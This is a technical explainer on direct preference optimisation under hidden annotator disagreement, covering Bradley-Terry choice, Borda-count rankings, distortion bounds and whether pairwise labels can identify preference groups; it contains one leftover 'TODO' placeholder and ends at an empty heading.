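# Hidden disagreement among annotators in direct preference optimisation, and whether three-way choices or tie labels are needed

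## What do preference labels record, and how does DPO use them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and DPO adjusts the model so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler, one-stage substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high scores.

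Both methods assume that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. But annotators do not always want the same things, and the data often do not show who wanted what. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that choices between two responses cannot reveal these hidden differences when each annotator supplies only one choice, even with unlimited annotators, but that choices among three responses can. To judge that argument, one needs to know what a label contains and how DPO uses it to change the model.

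### How people produce the labels

To make a chatbot, developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. For preference training, which comes later, they give prompts to the fine-tuned model, sample two responses to each, and show both to a labeller, who picks the better one. The resulting dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response the labeller picked and the one they rejected.

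Developers often reuse labels that someone else collected. For example, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on several datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two responses from an unidentified large language model, and the one the labeller preferred is marked. The requests range from astrophysics to relationship advice.

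A pairwise label records which of two responses a person preferred, with no option to call a tie. It doesn't record how strong the preference was or why the person had it. One labeller may pick the shorter of two answers because it is shorter, and another because the longer one contains an error, but their labels are the same.

Without a tie option, a dataset can also record a preference between two responses that were rated equally. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4, not a person, scored the answers. Two responses to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5 and differ only in formatting and the order of the facts. The version of the dataset that developers use for DPO still lists one as preferred and the other as rejected. DPO treats that label the same way as one in which a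 labeller rejected a dangerous answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to a scale of quality, DPO needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is as an answer. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B is then

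P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

Predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Rewards of 12 and 10 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 0, and Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to all the rewards for that prompt leaves the predictions unchanged.

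Inconsistency in the choices sets the unit of the scale. If 88 of 100 choices go to A, the fitted gap is about 2. If all 100 went to A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The twelve choices for B therefore keep the estimate finite, but the model treats them only as noise around a preference that all annotators share.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The aim is to find the π that maximises

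(average reward of its responses) − β × KL(π, π₀).

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses roughly like those people labelled, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

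This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards of 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, the optimal model gives the better response 88% of the time. This falls to 73% with a stronger penalty (β = 2) and rises to 98% with a weaker one (β = 0.5).

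For real text the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. DPO gets round the problem by using the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Read this way, any language model is the optimal model for some reward, and apart from the Z term one can compute that reward from how much more probable the model makes a response than the reference model did. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. With w for the winning response and l for the losing one,

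r(x, w) − r(x, l) = β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)).

The right-hand side is the reward margin, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards under the model being trained. In the toy case with β = 1, it is log(0.88 / 0.50) − log(0.12 / 0.50), which equals the original reward gap of 2 up to rounding.

What remains is ordinary statistics. If m is the margin for a label, σ(m) is the probability that the current model, taken as a model of the labeller, assigns to the choice that the labeller made. DPO minimises the average over the dataset of

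loss = −log σ(m).

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Computing the loss requires the probabilities of two stored responses under two models. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate new text during training.

### One training step

When a label records that a person chose A over B, the training program computes the margin m and shifts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The shift is proportional to a weight, σ(−m), which is the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite choice. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the weight is one half. The weight falls to 0.12 once the model favours A by a margin of 2, and it is 0.88 if the model favours B by 2. Labels that contradict the model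 therefore change it more than labels it already predicts. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

If 100 people judge the same pair, and 88 choose A and 12 choose B, the 88 labels push the margin up and the 12 push it down. As the margin grows, each label for A pushes less and each label for B pushes more. If nothing else moved the parameters, the pushes would balance at a margin of log(88 / 12), or about 2. This is the margin that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to an 88–12 split, and DPO ends up there whatever caused the split.

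### Random error and stable difference

The 88 to 12 split could come from random error. All 100 people may have the same tastes but find the choice not entirely clear-cut, so that each would pick A on most days and B on some. The split could also come from stable differences, where 88 people want a brief answer, 12 want a thorough one, and all of them would choose the same way again. A Bradley-Terry model with one reward per response describes the first population. In the second, there is no common reward gap of 2 to estimate.

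Agreement rates alone can't show whether annotators disagree because of random error or because their preferences differ. Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare machine-written summaries of forum posts. When the choice was between a DPO summary and one from a strong RLHF model, people agreed with each other on 65% of judgments. Agreement rose to 87% when both summaries came from the RLHF model but one was generated with a much worse setting. Random error alone could produce the 65%. If every pair had a reward gap of about 1.2, each person would pick the better summary 77% of the time, and two people would agree 65% of the time. But agreement would also be 65% if 77% of people always favoured one kind of summary and 23% always favoured the other.

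Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, formalise stable differences between people with user types, which are groups whose members share one reward function. Choices within a type still follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they include random error. The share of the whole population that prefers A is the average of the types' shares, weighted by the size of each type. If half the population has a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and the other half has a gap of 1 in favour of B, the first half prefers A 88% of the time, the second half 27%, and the population as a whole about 57.5%.

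Unobserved heterogeneity means systematic differences between people's preferences that the data do not record. Chidambaram and colleagues model it in two steps, in which each annotator first draws an unseen type from a finite set and then gives all their labels according to that type. They also assume that the prompts a person receives are unrelated to the person's type. To record these differences, researchers could ask annotators about themselves or have them rate each response on several dimensions, but Chidambaram and colleagues point out that somebody must then choose the dimensions in advance, and the cultural, political or geographical factors behind people's preferences are hard to anticipate.

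How much one can still recover depends on whether the data are anonymous, meaning that a label cannot be linked to the person who gave it or to that person's other labels. A dataset without names, ages or nationalities is not anonymous in this sense if it includes a random number for each labeller, because the number shows which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues count even a link between two labels as information about the annotator, and they use it to improve on DPO. EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues that alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training one DPO model per type, also tracks which labels came from the same annotator.

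The term "identification" comes from econometrics. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this to the distribution of preferences across a population. That distribution is identified if every other distribution would produce different choice frequencies for at least one set of responses, because enough observations of those choices would rule the others out. If two distributions produce the same frequencies for every set of responses, collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

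In the 88–12 case, unlimited anonymous labels on that one pair would establish the 88% figure exactly, but not whether the split came from labelling errors or real differences between annotators. Labels on other pairs might or might not settle this. The labels also can't identify a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but this is harmless because the constant doesn't change the optimal model. Failing to identify hidden groups can matter, because a developer who knew of them might train a separate model for each group or one model that compromises between them.

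### Three label formats and two meanings of "ternary"

There are two alternatives to the pairwise label. A three-way choice records which of three responses a person liked best. A tie label lets a person comparing two responses answer that they prefer neither.

| Format | Responses shown | Permitted answers | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | A and B | A, B | Whether the preference was strong or close to a coin toss |
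| Three-way choice | A, B and C | A, B, C | How the person would order the other two responses |
| Comparison with a tie label | A and B | A, B, tie | Why neither response won |

The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to three responses. The chance of choosing A is exp(r(x, A)) divided by the sum of the same expression for A, B and C. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The derivation of DPO still works, as Rafailov and colleagues note for rankings in general, because Z(x) still cancels. Tie labels need an extra assumption about when people call a tie, because the Bradley-Terry chances of A and B already add up to 1.

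Researchers use "ternary preference" for two different formats. Chidambaram and colleagues mean a three-way choice, in which the annotator must pick one of three responses. Guo and colleagues mean a comparison of two responses that can end in a win, loss or tie, so the annotator doesn't have to pick one. Chidambaram and colleagues want to find out how preferences vary across a population, whereas Guo and colleagues are concerned with noisy labels and pairs of nearly equal quality, and use a single reward function for everyone. A result in favour of one format is therefore not evidence for the other without a further argument.

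### When the claim about three responses appeared

EM-DPO predates the claim that DPO needs ternary preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) presented the algorithm on 23 May 2024, along with a method for combining the resulting models into one. That first version used only pairwise labels and did not discuss whether they can identify the annotator types. Its only remark on identification was about the constant that can be added to all the rewards for a prompt without affecting preferences. Its evidence was a small simulation with 200 artificial annotators from three groups, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. This was the version available when Shirali and colleagues objected in February 2025 that identifying EM-DPO's types "requires additional assumptions".

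Chidambaram and colleagues posted the revision on 17 October 2025, with "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences" now in the title. It has a new section on identification, which rests on a theorem that Jeremy Fox and three co-authors published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2012. It also has new experiments, one of which compares pairwise labels with three-way choices. The revised EM-DPO works with either format, and the diagram of the whole procedure still begins with collecting pairwise labels, so one could accept either the algorithm or the claim about label formats without the other. Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the new title in the proceedings of AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, in May 2026.

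## What does DPO learn when annotators disagree systematically?

When annotators want different things, DPO still learns a single ranking of the responses to each prompt, based on how often each response beats the alternatives in the dataset. This ranking can differ from one based on how much people value the responses on average, because a label shows which response a person preferred but not by how much.

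### Where the derivation breaks

In a Bradley-Terry population, the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating C, because each is a difference between two rewards. A mixture of such populations generally breaks this rule. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of annotator. One type gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 4. Overall, the second response beats the first 73.1% of the time, and the third beats the second 80.6% of the time. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the third would then have to beat the first 91.9% of the time, but the true figure is 91.7%. The difference is small here, but no single set of three rewards can reproduce all three win rates.

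The derivation of DPO fails at a specific step. Suppose a developer wants the model that maximises the average reward across types, minus the usual penalty. The formula for the optimal model still holds if one puts the average reward in place of r, so the margin of the best model equals the average reward gap. DPO then applies the logistic function σ to that margin to get the probability of a label. But the share of people who prefer A is the average of σ over the types' separate gaps, and

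average of σ(gap) ≠ σ(average gap).

In the earlier population, half the people have a gap of 2 in favour of A and half have a gap of 1 in favour of B. A gets 57.5% of the choices, so DPO learns a margin of 0.3. This is smaller than the average gap of 0.5, which would give A 62% of the choices if everyone shared it.

The error arises because the logistic curve flattens. Widening the gap between two responses from 0 to 2 raises the chance that the preferred one is chosen by 38 percentage points, but widening it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should, and DPO can even favour the response that people like less on average. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people prefer one response by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The alternative is ahead by 0.6 on average, yet the first response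 wins 56% of the choices.

### Why the ranking follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. With enough labels, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the dataset. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

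The proof is short. Treat the implicit reward r̂(y) of each response as a number that training can adjust freely. As with the 88–12 split, training settles where the upward and downward pushes on each reward cancel. For every response y, this means

average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = average of P(y over y′),

where both averages run over alternatives y′ drawn from the dataset. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and it rises with r̂(y). Since every response faces the same mix of alternatives, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

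The result covers only the order of the rewards, and Shirali and colleagues know of no general formula for their sizes. The rewards also measure change from the reference model. DPO increases the probability of the response with the highest Borda count by the largest factor, but that response can still be less probable than one to which the reference model gave a much higher probability. The proof assumes unlimited labels, independent draws of the two responses, and a model flexible enough to give each response its own reward. Real datasets have few comparisons per prompt, so the outcome also depends heavily on how the network generalises between prompts.

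Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on the preferences of its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, so mentioning it has a higher average value than leaving it out, but a lower Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda count can rank one response above another with a higher average value, even when a majority prefers the more valuable response in every pair.

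Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This fits the idea that a single reward averages over hidden standards, but it doesn't test the Borda formula. They tested the formula in a small synthetic experiment, where the learned rewards closely followed the Borda counts.

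### A compromise that nobody strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues show how DPO can favour a mediocre response, using three equally common types who judge summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

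Annotators of types A and C prefer a medium summary to a short one 73.1% of the time, and those of type B do so 4.7% of the time, which averages to 50.3% across the three types. Medium summaries also beat long ones 50.3% of the time on average, with types B and C preferring medium 73.1% of the time and type A 4.7%. Short and long summaries tie. Medium summaries therefore have the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward.

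A single Bradley-Terry population whose reward for medium summaries was about 0.013 higher than for the other two could have produced exactly these frequencies, so a developer who checked whether the log-odds add up would find nothing wrong.

The ranking error has little direct effect on the model in this example. If the reference model gives each length the same probability and β is 1, DPO produces medium summaries 33.6% of the time and each of the others 33.2%. The model with the best trade-off between average reward and penalty would produce medium summaries 26% of the time and each of the others 37%. When β is 0.1, DPO's figure for medium summaries rises only to 36%, while the best model's falls below 2%. DPO's main failure is that the strong preferences of types A and B cancel out, so it learns almost nothing from them.

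Shirali and colleagues simulated 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three types of annotator, whose favourite responses were at positions −10, 0 and 10. DPO favoured responses near 0, while the model that was best for average reward favoured those near −10 and 10.

### The choice of alternatives changes the winner

Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator judge three responses. Type A gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best. It also narrowly beats response 1, winning 50.2% of their comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 beats it in only 52.0%.

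Suppose response 3 makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, and the other two share the rest equally. Response 2 then has a Borda count of 0.5014 and response 1 has 0.5005, so DPO favours response 2. The order switches when response 3's share reaches about 3.7%, and at 4% response 1 leads by 0.5020 to 0.5018. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't fix this, because the winner depends on the proportions.

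These margins are tiny, but the margin is much larger in a similar example where both types give response 3 a reward of 2 and all three responses are sampled equally often. Response 1 then has a Borda count of 0.62 and response 2 has 0.55, although response 2 still has the higher average reward and wins the direct comparison. Without response 3 in the dataset, DPO would favour response 2. A developer who reuses someone else's labels also inherits that person's choice of alternatives, which may have had nothing to do with what users value.

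### Evidence from opinion surveys

To test whether this sensitivity also occurs outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They treated political leanings as user types and answer options as responses. For each group, they estimated the reward of every option from the share of people who chose it, using the multi-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. They calculated Borda counts with all options sampled equally often, then searched for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the ranking.

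They found such a change for 306 questions (20%). For 136 questions (9%), a change in sampling could replace the top option. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation distance was enough. This distance is the share of the sampling moved from some options to others.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count with equal sampling ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

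The analysis shows what could happen under its model of choice. The respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the pairwise frequencies are estimates. The method also assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards. The 20% figure is the share of rankings that some change in sampling could alter, because the search was for the most effective change. Moving almost a quarter of the sampling is a substantial change, and the share of rankings that would change between two ordinary datasets could be much lower.

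Shirali and colleagues also report that Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking for most questions. They suggest this may be because the groups often answered alike. The surveys therefore support the claim that the two rankings can differ on real opinions, but they don't show that such differences are common for chatbot responses.

Shirali and colleagues relabelled the Helpful and Harmless dataset with three simulated types of annotator who cared only about length, and used it to fine-tune the language model Llama-3-8B. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, but DPO agreed on only 67.4%. In theory both methods learn the same order, so hidden disagreement can't explain the 22-point gap. A loss that corrects for disagreement, using labels from every type, improved each method by about 4 points. Much of DPO's error in this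 test therefore came from something other than hidden disagreement, perhaps optimisation or how the model generalised.

### How much average utility can DPO lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half the best achievable average utility.

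The bounds depend on how reliably people choose what they value more. Let k measure this reliability, so that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)). Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight β in DPO. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

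D(k) = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

Some loss is unavoidable because pairwise labels can hide a minority's strong preferences. Suppose that 10.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 89.5% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.05. If people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases, their choices split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of responses. The labels therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other. This is why no method can, in general, learn the average reward from anonymous pairwise labels.

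Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF and DPO that Munos and colleagues published in 2024, achieves this lowest possible distortion. It looks for a model whose responses would win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any other model that stays equally close to the reference model. It does this without giving each response a score. These other models include the one with the highest average utility, so the method can't fall arbitrarily far behind it.

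DPO has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, its distortion is always at least somewhat worse than D(k), but never more than D(k) squared.

| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | k | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper bound for DPO without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |

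With a penalty, the worst case for DPO can grow exponentially with k, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, A, B and C. Most comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never produces it. DPO therefore scores A and B mainly by how they do against C. B can beat C more often than A does because a tiny minority of annotators loves B, even though A has a far higher average utility. The penalty keeps the trained model from producing C often, so it mostly produces B.

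That case needs a large mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the reference model produces. This can happen when developers reuse labels for another model's responses, and is less of a concern when they sample both responses from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues have no upper bound on DPO's distortion in the latter situation and describe the question as open. DPO's distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

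Nash learning removes the dependence on sampling in the example with three responses. It would choose response 2 however often response 3 appeared, because response 2 beats both of the others. But it still can't account for how strong the preferences are in either example. In the summary example, medium summaries narrowly beat both short and long ones, so without a penalty Nash learning would choose a medium summary every time.

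### Is Borda count a bad rule?

So far the standard of comparison has been average reward or utility, which is open to question. Borda count is a well-studied voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if people choose without error, a response's Borda count is its average percentile position across people's individual rankings. A person who cares intensely therefore has no more influence than a person who cares a little. This hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

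Average reward is also hard to measure, because the scale of a person's Bradley-Terry rewards depends on how consistently they choose. Someone who picks A 98% of the time gets four times the weight of someone who picks it 73% of the time. The first person may care more or may just be more careful. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same k and that all utilities lie on the same scale. The choice of which rule to use is partly a question of values.

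Two objections to Borda count remain even for someone who doesn't want to maximise average reward. Whoever selects the responses for comparison can change the result, and annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, including those where they prefer the rival. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that preference training can apply Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

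### When the harm is small

If all types have similar reward gaps, averaging before or after the logistic function makes little difference. The same is true if the gaps differ but are all small, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. If we divide every reward in the summary example by 4, medium summaries beat short ones only 48.2% of the time, close to the 47.9% that the average gap predicts, and Borda count puts medium last, as the average reward does.

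Large differences between people can also be harmless if they are spread evenly over the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average value rank responses in the same order when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. The proof also requires a mild condition on that distribution. The theorem fits personal quirks better than the summary example, where people disagree much more about short and long summaries than about medium ones.

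Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the loss within a group nearly disappears when its members share a favourite response and the training method takes account of the group. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A method that used each person's recorded group memberships, which anonymous labels don't include, reduced the figure to 1.08.

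## Can anonymous pairwise labels show that groups exist?

Anonymous pairwise labels can sometimes show that groups exist, because most mixtures of preferences produce a pattern of choices that no single reward function would. But when people with exactly opposite preferences cancel each other out, even unlimited labels look the same as those from a population with no preferences.

### Two populations with identical labels

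Suppose responses differ in one feature, such as formality. Each person has a weight, the reward that an extra unit of formality adds for them. In population A, everyone has a weight of 0. In population B, half the people have a weight of +2 and half have −2.

When one response is more formal than another by 1 unit, members of population A are indifferent, so they pick the more formal one 50% of the time. In population B, the half with a weight of +2 picks it 88% of the time and the half with a weight of −2 picks it 12% of the time, which also averages to 50%. If the responses differ by 2 units, the two halves pick it 98% and 2% of the time, and the average is again 50%. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so if each label comes from a different, unidentified person, no number of labels can tell the populations apart.

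DPO learns a margin of 0 for every pair in both cases and leaves the reference model unchanged. Nobody in population A loses anything as a result. For population B, suppose two responses are 1 unit apart, the reference model produces them equally often, and the penalty weight β is 1. Separate models for the two halves would then give each person the response they prefer 88% of the time instead of 50%.

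### The linear reward model

Chidambaram and colleagues prove this kind of failure for a linear reward model, in which a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features. They give relevance, informativeness and style as examples of features. Everyone sees the same features, but the weights vary from person to person. If θ is a person's list of weights and d is the list of differences between two responses' features, the share of the population that prefers the first response is

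P(d) = average of σ(θ · d) over the population,

where θ · d multiplies each weight by the matching difference and adds up the results.

Economists call this the random coefficients logit model, or mixed logit. Chidambaram and colleagues trace it to two 1980 studies of the American car market, and Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) describe it as widely used for thirty years. In that literature, the features describe products, and the aim is to infer how buyers' tastes vary.

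Lemma 4.1 of Chidambaram and colleagues states that pairwise labels do not identify the distribution of weights in this model. The proof uses a population in which half the people have weights θ and half have −θ. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two groups' probabilities of choosing any given response add up to 1, so every comparison splits 50–50.

To show that identification fails, the proof still needs two different populations that produce the same label frequencies. Chidambaram and colleagues name "β vs. −β" as the two, with β standing for the weights. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a population in which everyone has a weight of +2 is easy to tell from one in which everyone has −2. The proof can be completed because the calculation works for any θ, so weights of ±2, weights of ±3 and a weight of 0 all produce the same label frequencies.

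The same argument covers every distribution that is symmetric about zero, meaning that each set of weights is exactly as common as its opposite. If we match each person with someone who has the opposite weights, the two people's labels split 50–50 on average. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric whatever its width, so the labels cannot show whether people differ mildly in taste or are deeply divided.

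### What pairwise labels do determine

Chidambaram and colleagues do not ask what one can still learn from pairs, but a short calculation gives the answer. With a single feature, θ and d are ordinary numbers. Subtracting one half from the logistic function leaves an odd function, which means that changing the sign of its input only changes the sign of its output. The power series of an odd function contains only odd powers. Averaging that series over the population gives

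P(d) = 1/2 + (d/4) × avg(θ) − (d³/48) × avg(θ³) + (d⁵/480) × avg(θ⁵) − …

The averages of θ, θ³, θ⁵ and so on are the odd moments of the weights. If a developer could measure P(d) exactly for a range of small differences d, the slope of the curve at zero would give the first moment, the third derivative at zero would give the third, and so on. The even moments (the averages of θ², θ⁴ and so on) do not appear in the formula. All the odd moments are 0 in populations A and B. The average of θ² is 0 in A and 4 in B, but this difference does not affect the labels.

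The series converges only when θ × d is between about −3 and 3, so the argument is simplest if nobody's weight exceeds some limit in size. The moments then also determine the distribution, as *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) notes for distributions with bounded support. The odd moments alone determine how much more common each weight is than its opposite, but not how common the two are together.

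Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, derived the same division without assuming logistic noise. They rescaled each person's weights to a point on a sphere, so the share of people who choose an option is the share of points in one hemisphere. The shares in opposite hemispheres always add up to 100%, so the symmetric part of the distribution contributes exactly one half to every choice frequency, whatever its shape. Their argument needs features that vary over an unlimited range, whereas the power series needs only small differences but relies on the logistic curve.

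### Which groups stay hidden

Suppose 70% of people give formality a weight of +2 and 30% give it a weight of −2. The choices of the 30% with −2 cancel out those of an equal number with +2, leaving 40% with +2. The labels are therefore identical to those of a population in which 40% have a weight of +2 and 60% are indifferent. In both populations, the more formal response wins 65% of comparisons when the two responses differ by 1 unit of formality and 69% when they differ by 2 units.

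These labels do show that people differ. The log-odds for 1 unit are 0.63, so under a single Bradley-Terry model the log-odds for 2 units would be 1.26, and the more formal response would win 78% of the time. A developer who assumed that each individual follows the Bradley-Terry model could conclude that the population is mixed. With unlimited labels and the linear model, the developer could also work out that 40% have a weight of +2 and that the other 60% have no net effect, but not whether that 60% is indifferent or evenly divided.

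Anonymous pairwise labels leave the distribution of weights in a population partly undetermined only if the population includes people with exactly opposite weights, or people with no preferences, whose zero weights are their own opposites. For example, if half have a weight of +2 and half have −1, no other distribution of bounded weights produces the same labels.

With several features, the condition is much harder to meet, because two people are opposites only if they disagree about all of them. Suppose everyone in populations A and B also gives accuracy a weight of 1. Pairs that differ only in formality still split 50–50 in both populations, and pairs that differ only in accuracy by 1 unit split 73–27 in both. But when one response is both more formal and more accurate by 1 unit, it wins 73% of the time in population A and only 61% in population B. The figure for B is an average of people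 who like formality, who choose that response 95% of the time, and people who dislike formality, who choose it 27% of the time.

The shared preference for accuracy moves the comparison away from the middle of the logistic curve. At the middle, a reward gap of +2 raises one person's chance of choosing a response by as much as a gap of −2 lowers another's. If both people already lean towards that response, the extra +2 adds less than the −2 takes away, because the curve is flattening, so their average chance of choosing it falls. The size of this drop depends on how widely people's weights on formality vary, which is the information that was missing before.

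Gautier and Kitamura prove more generally that binary choices identify the whole distribution of weights if all the weights lie in one hemisphere. It is enough for one weight to have the same sign for everyone, such as the weight on price in their example. Most users presumably prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, so many real populations may avoid the worst case that Lemma 4.1 describes. But this helps only if the dataset includes pairs that differ in both the disputed feature and the one everyone values, so labels on pairs of equally accurate responses would not help.

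Groups that are nearly opposed are almost as hard to detect as exact opposites. If formality is the only feature, and half the people give it a weight of +2 and the other half −1.9, the choice frequencies never move more than 0.6 percentage points away from 50%. Even at the most informative difference in formality, a developer would need about 30,000 labels for that deviation to reach two standard errors. This would only show that people are not indifferent on average. Showing that they belong to different groups would also require the shape of the curve that relates choice frequency to the difference in formality. Gautier and Kitamura call recovering the distribution of weights an ill-posed problem because small errors in the measured frequencies can produce large errors in the estimate.

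In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, two of them with exactly opposite preferences. Each annotator supplied one label by choosing which of two phrases better suited their personality. The opposed types each made up 30% of the population. One had weights of 3, 0, 2, 0 and −2.5 on five personality traits, and the other had the same weights with the signs reversed. The third type made up the remaining 40% and had weights of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0. In theory, pairwise labels from this population are the same as if the opposed types were indifferent. Models trained on such labels with EM-DPO predicted the opposed types' choices with accuracies of only 51.5% and 55.0%, compared with 65.1% for the third type. Models trained with the types known reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0% respectively, so the opposed types were not intrinsically harder to predict.

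### Recovering the average weight

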